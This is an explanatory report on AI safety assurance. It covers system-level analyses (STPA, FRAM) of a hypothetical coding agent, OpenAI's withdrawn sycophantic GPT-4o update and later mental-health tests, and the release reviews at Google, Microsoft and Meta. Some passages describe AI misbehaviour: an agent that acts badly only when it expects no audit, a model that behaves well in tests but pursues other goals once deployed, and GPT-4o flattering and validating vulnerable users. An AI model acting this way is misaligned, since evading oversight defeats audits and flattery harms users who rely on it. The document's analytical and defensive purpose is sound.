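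Falzone and Treynor Sloss, both from Google, describe a 2021 outage at the company that shows what such an analysis can reveal. An automated tool reduced a service's allowance of computing resources whenever the service consistently used less than its share. The tool received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it scheduled a cut. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but the system sent no alert that a cut was pending. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage.

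The tool's calculation was correct for the figure it received. Engineers had focused closely on how it adjusted allowances and much less on the information it relied on, a pattern Falzone and Treynor Sloss say they often see. For those weeks the system was in a hazardous state but no loss had occurred yet, and one person with the right information could have cancelled the cut. The coding agent's company could make the same mistake with its 45-minute hold, which only postpones the harm if nobody learns that a change is waiting.

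Google later used STPA much more widely. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that each analysis took weeks of engineers' time and that the analyses together revealed hundreds of scenarios, which Google dealt with through quick fixes and longer-term redesign. *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) mentions that one presenter has applied STPA and a related accident-investigation method to dozens of critical systems over five years. Google is also adapting STPA to be more practical for commercial software, according to its podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*.

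In this case, a system-level analysis changed what a company built. But the figure of four incidents is the engineers' own judgement, and the accounts do not show how many of the same faults a fault tree or an experienced reviewer would have found. Google also has enough outages to learn whether its analysts are looking for the right problems, whereas an AI company has no past catastrophes to check its analysis against. Finally, a tool that adjusts allowances does not change its behaviour to suit the people watching it, as a coding agent might.

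### Safeguards that weaken through ordinary work

Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel described in a 2012 book, to look for problems that can arise even when every control works as designed. They divide the work into activities and record up to six features of each: its input, its output, the conditions that must hold before it starts, the resources it uses, what regulates it, and its timing. Because the output of one activity affects others, small variations can combine. The analysts therefore consider what would happen if several activities were at the poor end of their acceptable range at once.

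Carlucci and colleagues model six activities at the AI company. Developers give the agent tasks, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated checks decide what enters the codebase, and monitors examine the agent's sessions. Other staff provide the computing infrastructure and set the policies. The policies shape the first four activities, so if the policies become less effective, the safeguards weaken together. The researchers contrast this correlated drift with fault trees. Such drift can occur even if nobody relaxes a rule.

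Suppose ten reviewers each spend four hours a day on the agent's code. At 200 changes a day, they have 12 minutes for each. If the agent's output grows by 10% a month, it will make about 628 changes a day after a year. The reviewers will then have less than four minutes for each, though the company can still truthfully say that a person reviews every change.

The review done in those four minutes may also be less independent than it seems. The agent supplies an explanation with its code, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first may look for signs that it is right instead of judging the code for themselves. The researchers think this could affect careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. Over many months, the agent's own tests and documentation also become part of the standard reviewers use to judge its later work, so a consistent bias in the agent could start to look normal.

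A new model can make existing safeguards inadequate as soon as staff start using it. If the old agent worked for ten minutes at a time, taking two actions a minute, the person who checked the result at the end had 20 actions to check. If the new agent works for six hours at the same pace, that person has 720. The new agent may also behave differently from the one for which staff set the monitor's alert levels. Carlucci and colleagues warn that this mismatch between model and safeguards could arise when staff receive a new model before the company has finished testing it, which is the kind of early access that the safety officer may approve.

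The new model may not cross any capability threshold, so someone has to test how long it can work unaided and what kinds of mistakes it makes, and give the results to the people who set the alert levels and review schedules.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, December 2025) uses STAMP to list ways people could lose control of a system that contains AI. It considers how each part of the control loop could go wrong: the people in charge, their means of acting, the system itself and the feedback it provides. The paper recommends regular audits of controls and a formal procedure for managing changes to a system.

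Many of the causes identified in the analysis are organisational. A company may depend so heavily on an AI system that nobody is willing to switch it off, even when they know they should. The company may relax its rules after a year without accidents, even though it may just have been lucky. Overseers may underestimate the AI and set safeguards that are too weak, or overestimate it and rely on it for work it cannot do. A capability test could correct both errors, but it would do little to make people willing to switch the system off.

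Barrett and colleagues tried their list on a fictional intelligence agency that uses AI agents to search chats for bomb threats, and found that many entries applied. The study covers only a simple arrangement in which people oversee a system already in operation. It leaves out the managers and regulators above them, interactions among agents, and people who deliberately undermine control. The researchers did not compare their list with one from another method. Sean Fillingham is an author of both this study and the analysis of the coding agent, so their similar findings are not independent confirmation.

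### What the public record cannot settle

Carlucci and colleagues did not observe anyone at work. This limits FRAM most, because Hollnagel designed it to study what people actually do, and public documents show only what companies say their staff do. The hurried reviews and the mismatch after a model change, like the drift, are therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

Their results also depend on judgement. Other analysts could draw the company's boundary elsewhere, choose different controllers and identify different hazards from the same documents. The methods make these choices visible so that critics can dispute them. The researchers discarded two of their FRAM patterns, one because the company's existing safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. They also had to set aside FRAM's usual assumption that technology behaves consistently,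 because an AI agent's output varies much as a person's does.

The researchers identify eight hazards and some 30 types of scenario, but do not estimate their likelihood or rank them. They leave both tasks to people inside a company, who can see how often incidents happen and how quickly staff respond. They suggest tracking the time from alert to intervention, the volume of agent-written code for each reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to access rules. Companies would publish summary figures and give the details to an auditor in confidence, because the details might help an attacker.

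These measurements would help a manager notice that reviews were becoming hurried. They would not show how much damage a bad change could do or whether the model was able to make one. No company took part in the study, so no decision can be traced to it.

### An agent that works against its safeguards

Better records would not remove another limit of FRAM, which is its assumption that variations come from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption would no longer hold if an agent deliberately adapted its behaviour to avoid oversight.

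Random audits can be much less effective at catching deliberate misbehaviour than honest mistakes. Suppose a company examines a random 10% of the agent's sessions in depth, and the agent makes the same honest mistake in 20 sessions. The chance that the auditors examine at least one of those sessions is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. This assumes that the mistake is equally likely whether or not anyone examines the session. If the agent misbehaves only when it has reason to think nobody will look, the true chance could be far lower, and a long run of clean audits would be weak evidence of good behaviour.

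A threat model makes analysts consider this possibility. The actor is the agent, the capability is recognising when people are likely to check its work, and the outcome is the loss of control that Carlucci and colleagues set out to study. Testers can then look for that capability, and the company can decide how far to trust its audits. Without the threat model, a FRAM analyst might reasonably treat the 88% as a measure of safety.

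STPA can accommodate a hostile agent more easily, because an analyst can ask what would happen if the feedback were false. Barrett and colleagues include an AI system that behaves well in tests but pursues other goals once deployed. However, an analyst can't learn from STPA whether a particular model could do this. Barrett and colleagues also leave open whether their approach would work for AI far more capable than its overseers. They suggest it might still be useful if it showed designers that nobody could control the planned system and that they therefore shouldn't build it.

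Mylius describes how threat modelling and STPA could inform each other. Threat models set the scope of an STPA study, and capability tests correct the controllers' beliefs about the model. The study, in turn, can reveal harms that the threat models left out and show where a company needs a capability threshold.

In the invented case of the exposed files, staff took 45 minutes to notice and stop the agent. The company could therefore set a threshold at the ability to cause severe damage within 45 minutes, using the access the agent already has. A model that needed an hour would fall below the threshold. If growing queues later stretched the response to two hours, the same model could do the damage before anyone stopped it, and the company would have to restrict the model's access or speed up the response.

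## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers noticed something slightly wrong with a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it anyway, but withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. The fullest account is OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in which the company admitted that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

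Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies users reported. One user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

### Changes that looked good separately

OpenAI refines its models through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

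Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward signal based on them probably added to the sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user describes a hopeless business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the frank answer 8 and the flattering one 5. User ratings score the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. Three changes to training each move ten percentage points of weight from the main signal to user ratings.

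| Weight of the main signal | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (before the changes) | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| 70% (one change) | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| 60% (two changes) | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| 50% (all three) | 6.5 | 7.0 |

With only one or two of the changes, the frank answer would still score higher than the sycophantic one. OpenAI evaluated the model with all the changes combined before release, but none of its tests measured sycophancy.

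The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI staff watched early use over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, to limit the damage, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

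### What each check could find

OpenAI had several kinds of check, and its post-mortem describes the purpose of each:

| Check | What it was built to find | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) | Ability in maths, coding and chat; personality; usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks by experienced staff | Whether the model felt helpful and followed OpenAI's rules for its behaviour | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
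| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus bad answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Frontier risk tests, for potentially frontier models | Ability to cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or bioweapons | Not reported |
| Red teaming, for frontier models and risky new products | Weakness against known harms, and new risks | Not reported |
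| A/B tests, which give the new version to a small group of users | Whether users liked it | They seemed to |

OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress, and the results did not usually block a launch. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but this work was not yet part of the release process. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had told the hands-on testers to look for it, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style.

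OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the testers' unease. It chose the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test would have been weak evidence of safety even if people didn't like flattery. If the update led 1 in 100,000 users to serious harm each week, the expected number of cases in a one-week test with 50,000 users would be 0.5, with a 61% chance of seeing none. Among 500 million users, the expected number would be 5,000 a week. If a case occurred during the test, the user might well have given a thumbs-up to the reply that caused it.

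### Why a capability threshold would not have helped

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. GPT-4o could already write flattery on request, and the update changed how often it flattered people who had not asked for it. A test of GPT-4o's ability to help build a weapon could have given the same result before and after the update.

Most threat models for misuse also start with someone who wants to cause harm, but here the users wanted help or reassurance, and OpenAI wanted to satisfy them. Sycophancy could fit Google DeepMind's broad definition of misalignment, which includes biases learned in training, but a company would still need to measure the bias.

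In the invented example, 5,000 serious injuries a week would be enough to meet OpenAI's own definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. But the injuries would happen in thousands of separate conversations, and no test of the model's most dangerous abilities would count them.

Ten days before the update, according to Georgetown Law, OpenAI had removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assessed under its frontier safety framework. Keeping that category would probably not have exposed the model's sycophancy. Persuasion tests, such as those in Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation, measure whether a model can change what people believe or do, but a sycophantic model can do harm by agreeing with a belief the user already holds.

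### Would a system-level analysis have caught it?

OpenAI has not published a system-level safety analysis of its release process from before the update, so what one would have found can only be inferred. An analyst following Leveson and Thomas would have begun with a loss, such as a user coming to harm after acting on ChatGPT's encouragement. The corresponding hazard might be "the assistant endorses a dangerous plan or a delusion while the user is relying on it". The analyst would then have asked which check would reveal this hazard, and would probably have found that only the testers' impressions could, and that those impressions could not stop a release.

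The analyst might also have noticed that user approval helped both to train the model and to decide whether the trained model was good enough. Any fault in approval as a measure of quality would therefore affect both the product and its test. Engineers look for this kind of common cause in a fault tree, and the remedy is a check that does not depend on whether users are pleased.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy. Comparing the Model Spec with the release tests would have shown that nobody was checking this requirement. OpenAI's 2022 analysis of Codex had already used a suitable list of losses, which included psychological injury.

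It is less likely that the analyst would have predicted this particular update would go wrong. Sycophancy stands out in hindsight, but at the time it would have been one item on a long list of possible faults. OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so an older analysis might have given the hazard little attention.

OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy, and its testers had voiced doubts about the update. A system-level safety analysis would have changed the decision to release it only if the analysis had led OpenAI to add a sycophancy test that could block a release, or to give someone the authority to stop a release based on testers' doubts. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's brief still raised the question of who had authorised the update.

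### New grounds for stopping a release

The evidence from users promptly led OpenAI to withdraw the update. The company also changed its rules, promising to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

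In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic and gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. Two months later, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models, which already covered suicide. OpenAI described the emotional reliance test as a check for replies that break its policies on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it.

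On the new automated tests, the August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies only 50% of the time in difficult conversations about emotional reliance and 27% of the time in those about mental health. An October update raised these scores to 97% and 92%. Clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o found a smaller gain, with 42% fewer undesired replies on emotional reliance and 39% fewer on mental health. The automated comparison started from the August GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o, so the difference in gains does not prove that the automated scores were too generous. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

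OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of distress or attachment in a given week. Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, set one of them beside the chief executive's figure of 800 million weekly users. At that size, small percentages stand for many people:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
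|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change the figures a great deal. Suppose that 500 in every million users show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds 400 of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 of the other users, or about 500 people. The company would report 0.09% when the true share was 0.05%, and most of the people flagged would show no such signs.

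### The tests in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI had replaced fixed conversations with simulated ones for these three subjects. Another program simulates a difficult user and responds to each reply, so problems that develop over a long exchange can appear. The score is the share of the model's replies that comply with OpenAI's policies. In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, reported that the score for emotional reliance fell from 99.5% to 96.3%, a change that was not statistically significant.

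A clearer warning came in August with OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). The updated GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the model it replaced on all three tests:

| Simulated conversations | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The share of self-harm replies that broke the rules tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant increase. If rule-breaking replies occurred independently, the chance of at least one in a ten-reply conversation would rise from about 29% to 65%. But real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, and OpenAI made the tests much harder than ordinary use.

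OpenAI released the model anyway. It explained that undesirable replies had not increased in online experiments, and promised to keep monitoring and to investigate the discrepancy. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave good results from real users more weight than a warning from another source. The online evidence was more relevant this time because OpenAI was looking for harmful replies instead of counting users' approval. But OpenAI gave no figures for those experiments, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were large enough to detect a rare failure.

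In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three tests, while the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna performed about as well as their predecessors. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) listed another test, MentalHealthBench, alongside the simulated conversations.

The tests are now a regular part of OpenAI's releases. For several biological tests, the Astra card gives a score that indicates High capability, the level at which OpenAI requires extra safeguards, but it compares the mental health results with those of earlier models instead. Without a fixed minimum score, five successive releases could each lose one percentage point, too little to be statistically significant, leaving the last one five points worse than the model before the first.

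The measure is also narrow. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, objected that such tests measure only whether a model violated policy. A model could pass the emotional reliance test by encouraging people to see their friends, and still praise a ruinous investment. Neither the May card nor the August one has a section on sycophancy, the fault that led to the withdrawal. OpenAI may test for it privately. *改進 ChatGPT 中的 GPT‑5.6 Sol,並擴大免費版用戶的使用範圍* (2026), the Chinese version of OpenAI's August announcement, described the new model as offering useful corrections when agreement alone would not help.

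### The update and wider claims about mental health

There is strong evidence that the April update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, because OpenAI admitted it and users reported examples. There is much less evidence about how many people it harmed, because the full release lasted only a few days and the reported replies do not show what users did next.

Georgetown Law's brief also describes more serious cases from a *New York Times* investigation. ChatGPT told one man that he could fly from a 19-storey building if he believed hard enough. Another man, who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, formed a romantic attachment to the chatbot and died after charging at police officers with a knife. These cases are reasons to take sycophancy seriously, but the brief does not attribute them to the April update. OpenAI has since reported that a court has coordinated mental health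 lawsuits involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. These lawsuits may produce better evidence about particular users, but a lawsuit does not prove that a chatbot caused an illness.

The usage figures can't show how ChatGPT affected users' mental health either. Some of the 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania would have been ill without ChatGPT, some may have become worse because of it, and others may have found help through it. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare similar people who used different versions of the model. OpenAI's A/B tests already create such groups, so the company could follow both for several months and count signs of crisis as well as thumbs-up ratings.

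## Google and Microsoft's separate reviews for severe risks and other harms

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised that ordinary faults in a model's behaviour could block a release. Google and Microsoft each have one set of rules for severe risks and another for everything else, so a product can pass one review and fail the other. Both companies explain in some detail how they test for severe risks but say much less about what happens when the results conflict.

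### Google's five steps

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1 of rules the company first published in 2024. It has five steps, which can be illustrated with a hypothetical model that gives novices useful help with chemical weapons.

The first step is to identify the risks. Google has chosen four areas: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined area for AI research and misalignment. Its staff use threat models for each area to work out the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm, which Google calls a critical capability level. In April 2026 it added lower tracked capability levels in two areas for harm that is significant but not severe.

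| Area | Tracked level | Critical level | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to risk significant harm | Gives the same people enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | None | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected severe harm | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected severe harm | 2+ |
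| AI research and misalignment | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control | Has substantially accelerated AI progress | 3 |
| | | Can replace any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | 4 |

The security levels follow RAND's scale for protecting a model's files against theft. Google added Level 2+, which includes extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

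The second step is to test the model's abilities before its first release outside the company. Testers give it tools and computing time similar to what users might have. They also set an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, so that a model does not reach that level unnoticed between assessments. A later version needs a full assessment only if it has gained abilities that could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. An update like the one to GPT-4o would probably not need a full assessment.

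Third, Google applies safeguards to protect the model's files and make misuse harder.

In the fourth step, staff assess the residual risk. They can consider how well the safeguards resist attack, how many people will have access and how often people have attempted similar misuse. If the model has reached a critical level, they must also write a safety case.

They can also consider whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards. Suppose 100 people want help with a chemical weapon, and a rival's model would help 90 of them. Google's model could help at most ten more, however poor its safeguards. That is a fair estimate of the effect of releasing Google's model, but if the rival reasons the same way about Google, neither company has much reason to improve its safeguards.

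The last step is to decide whether to accept the risk. Google considers the risk acceptable if the model has reached no tracked or critical level. The chemical-weapons model has reached one, so Google can release it only after "the appropriate governance function" has judged the residual risk acceptable. Google does not name this body. For misuse, the requirement covers only releases outside the company, so staff could keep developing and using the model internally. For AI research and misalignment, the requirement also covers high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research.

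Google concedes that these judgements are partly subjective and says it balances safety with innovation. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises Google for not explaining how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm. The difference determines whether the chemical-weapons model needs a safety case.

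### Google's other reviews

Google's AI Principles are its general rules for developing and using AI. According to Google (2025), they guide both its severe-risk framework and its other policies, which cover matters such as child safety, sexual content and medical information.

According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Applications built on the models go through separate expert reviews and forums. An AGI Futures Council, which includes senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on long-term questions but does not approve launches.

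Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council has worked at an earlier stage, guiding, together with the AI Principles, how safety teams evaluate a range of possible risks. Google does not mention the council in the framework or list it among the governance forums in the 2026 report, so its current authority over a release is unclear.

Google conducted both kinds of review for the launch of Gemini 3. It reported that the model was less sycophantic and better at resisting hidden malicious instructions. It published a separate report on the critical capability levels, explaining why it considered the model safe to release. These reports are some evidence that Google follows its procedure, but they do not show whether either group of reviewers used the other's results.

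According to the framework, other considerations may lead Google to apply stricter safeguards than the severe-risk rules require, so passing the severe-risk review does not guarantee a model's release. But Google does not explain whether the Launch Review forum is the unnamed "governance function", whether its members see all the evidence, or who settles a dispute. The GovAI researcher similarly complains that Google does not identify who can block a deployment.

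Without those names, outsiders also struggle to judge changes in the organisation. In 2024, according to Google's *Building for our AI future*, the company moved some responsibility teams into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to where it builds its models. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would move out of Google DeepMind and into Google's global affairs organisation, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some people inside Google feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to identify risks in new models.

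The severe-risk review may have a similar overlap. Stanford's *Tom Lue*, an undated profile of a Google DeepMind vice president, lists legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance among the teams he oversees. A reviewer whose manager also handles government relations may find it harder to argue for an embarrassing delay, though none of this proves that policy concerns have influenced a safety decision.

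### Microsoft's two sets of rules

Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff first use general tests of skills such as reasoning and software engineering to find models that might be dangerous. Those models get a deeper assessment, which rates each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical. A model would rate high if it gave someone with a general science education meaningful help in developing and delivering a known chemical weapon. Microsoft would then have to lower the rating to medium or low, and it promises to pause both development and deployment if it cannot.

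The Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision. They receive a recommendation that must include, among other things, an argument that the model's benefits outweigh the residual risk. The process is also subject to internal audit and board oversight, and employees can report concerns anonymously.

In February 2026 Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the abilities it tracks, but set no thresholds for them. It says it is still researching how to test for them and what level of risk to accept. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) notes that the year's changes to the framework did not reflect shifts in operational policy. The additions are therefore not evidence that Microsoft can now stop a model because of either one.

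Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard applies to all its AI models, platforms and applications. Every product has to meet core requirements, and some have to meet extra ones, for example if they include a frontier model or involve emotionally sensitive conversations. The requirements for frontier models match those of the company's severe-risk framework, so a product team that follows the Standard should also meet the framework's requirements.

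Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI works with product teams on "sensitive uses", which are those that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The office sits under a Responsible AI Council led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The council holds quarterly oversight meetings, but Microsoft does not specify who rules on a disputed sensitive use.

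In the year to June 2026, Microsoft conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, about ten every working day, and supported more than 450 sensitive-use reviews. These figures don't show how many reviews led to a refusal or delay, so we can't judge from them how strict the process is.

Microsoft's case studies are better evidence. Testers of an image generator, MAI-Image-1, found that it sometimes added children to scenes without being asked. The team made the filter stricter, although this also blocked some harmless images. Reviewers of Copilot Health, a medical assistant, worried that users would leave out important details, such as a recent long flight when asking about calf pain. The team designed the assistant to ask follow-up questions and first offered it only to selected American adults. In both cases a review seems to have led to a safeguard, though Microsoft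 chose which cases to publish.

### Meta's plan to automate reviews

The number of reviews gives companies a reason to automate them. Microsoft already has employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software then selects the relevant requirements. Meta's staff had reviewed almost all new features for risks to privacy, children and public debate, but NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) described internal documents outlining a plan to soon automate up to 90% of the company's risk assessments.

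Meta's product teams would fill in a questionnaire and receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the steps required before launch. According to TipRanks' *Meta plans to automate many of product risk assessments*, a summary of NPR's reporting, the plan covered sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and human experts would still handle novel and complex issues.

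Both accounts could be true if about 90% of Meta's decisions really are low-risk. The result then depends on how well Meta sorts them. For example, if 100 of 10,000 product changes a year are dangerous, human reviewers who check all 10,000 might miss ten of the dangerous ones. Under the new plan, an automated system might send 1,000 changes to human experts, including 95 of the dangerous ones, and wrongly approve the other five. If the experts use their extra time well and miss only three of the 95, eight dangerous changes get through instead of ten. If they miss seven, 12 get through. Outsiders would need Meta's real error rates to judge the plan.

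*Does Meta Care About User Safety*, by the American privacy group EPIC, argues that AI cannot accurately assess risks that depend on how people and society use a product. Meta has also been legally required to review the privacy of product updates since 2012, under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. The documents NPR obtained are evidence of what Meta intended, but not of how well the new reviews worked.

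### A companion app that passes one review

Suppose each of the three companies builds a companion app on a model it has already released. The app remembers what users tell it and messages them when they have been quiet for a while. The model is well below every severe-risk threshold. But in a trial of 10,000 lonely teenagers, 200 more withdraw from their friends than in a comparison group of the same size. At the same rate, if 5 million similar teenagers used the app, 100,000 more would withdraw.

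At Google, the app would probably not lead to a new severe-risk assessment because the model's abilities have not changed. The critical level for manipulation covers changes to beliefs and behaviour only in high-stakes settings and only when they result in severe harm. The app would still have to pass Google's application review, which checks whether the safeguards are adequate, and Google says it enforces stronger protections for users under 18. The reviewers should demand changes based on this description, but Google's published rules do not show who could overrule them.

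Microsoft's rules connect the two reviews more clearly. Microsoft may deploy a model with low or medium ratings only in line with its Responsible AI programme's requirements, so passing the severe-risk review would not be enough. The app would count as a sensitive use if the withdrawal amounted to significant psychological injury. It would also fall under a new policy on sensitive interactions, which sets limits to help users avoid emotional entanglement and adds safeguards for young people. Microsoft would have to change the app, though it is unclear who would decide whether the changes were sufficient.

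Under Meta's reported plan, human experts would examine the app if Meta considered it novel or complex. Otherwise, the product team might receive an instant list of requirements based on a questionnaire it had filled in itself.

### One review or two

Separate reviews let a company use specialists suited to each kind of harm. A chemist who can tell whether a model's advice on nerve agents would work may know little about how lonely teenagers respond to a chatbot. Microsoft worked with eight outside firms and government institutes on subjects such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and with ten firms on more general AI testing.

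Secrecy is another reason for separate reviews. A detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help an attacker, so few people should see it, and the staff who check thousands of product features a year do not need it.

Separate reviews can also make it harder to relax a limit on catastrophic risk for the sake of a popular feature. Microsoft's promise to pause leaves less room for such trade-offs than Google's search for an "acceptable" residual risk, although Microsoft's managers still have to judge whether a rating is high or medium.

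The main danger of separate reviews is that some risks are assigned to nobody. For the companion app, the severe-risk team would find no dangerous new ability. If the product reviewers looked only for forbidden content, they would find nothing wrong either, because each message might be friendly and harmless. Someone has to be responsible for measuring whether users lose touch with their friends.

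Both teams also need the same facts about deployment, including who will use the product and which tools the model can use. If a product manager expands a trial from 1,000 adults to 5 million teenagers and tells only the privacy team, the severe-risk team's estimate of misuse may be out of date.

Some safeguards reduce one risk and increase another. The severe-risk team might want to keep every conversation for a year to catch people planning attacks. A privacy reviewer would object, because teenagers tell the companion things they would not tell their parents. A strict chemistry filter might block a parent's urgent question about a poison. Microsoft says it weighs safety and security against privacy in its monitoring, but a joint meeting before release would force the specialists to settle such conflicts openly.

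Companies could keep the specialist tests separate but make the release decision jointly. Both teams would work from the same description of the product, and either could stop the release. A named executive could overrule them only by recording the reasons. But two vetoes would stop more harmless products. If each team independently blocked 10% of them, together they would block 19%. A combined score would block fewer, but a good result on chemical weapons could then offset a bad one on harm to teenagers.

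There seems to be no published case at Google or Microsoft in which one review cleared a product and the other stopped it. Either company could publish one by stating which team objected, who made the final decision and what changed before release, none of which would be useful to an attacker.

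## Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation

Either of Google's reviews could cover harmful manipulation. Threat models describe misuse, such as a fraudster instructing an AI model to talk people out of their savings. A system-level analyst would be more likely to look for manipulation that nobody requested, such as a shop's assistant frightening customers into buying a brand of vitamin when the shop had only told it to sell that brand. Google DeepMind's researchers have tested for both kinds of behaviour in experiments with more than 10,000 people.

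### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed that developers and others evaluate AI at three layers. They took from system safety the idea that context determines whether a capability causes harm, so each layer adds more context. For manipulation, the layers might look like this:

| Layer | What evaluators study | Example |
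|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model and what it produces | Count the manipulative tactics in its replies |
| Human interaction | The people who use it | Compare their beliefs before and after a conversation |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the natural environment | Track trust in news media as more people use chatbots |

Evaluators can work on all three layers at once. Weidinger and colleagues reviewed the safety tests that existed in October 2023 and found that most examined capability and few examined the other two layers.

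Societal impact assessment is the study of how a technology changes communities, institutions or the economy, and who gains or loses. This kind of assessment requires the third layer. An assessor might measure trust in local news in 50 towns, wait a year, and compare the towns where chatbot use grew quickly with similar towns where it grew slowly. Tests at the first two layers could not detect a fall in trust, though they could suggest why it happened.

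This work is difficult because many other things change in a town over a year. Weidinger and colleagues also note that the direct effects may not be known until after release. Before then, assessors have to rely on forecasts and on experience with comparable technologies.

### The experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), which Google DeepMind released in March 2026, describes nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers recruited 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. The study is at the second layer, with some measurements at the first. Weidinger worked on both papers.

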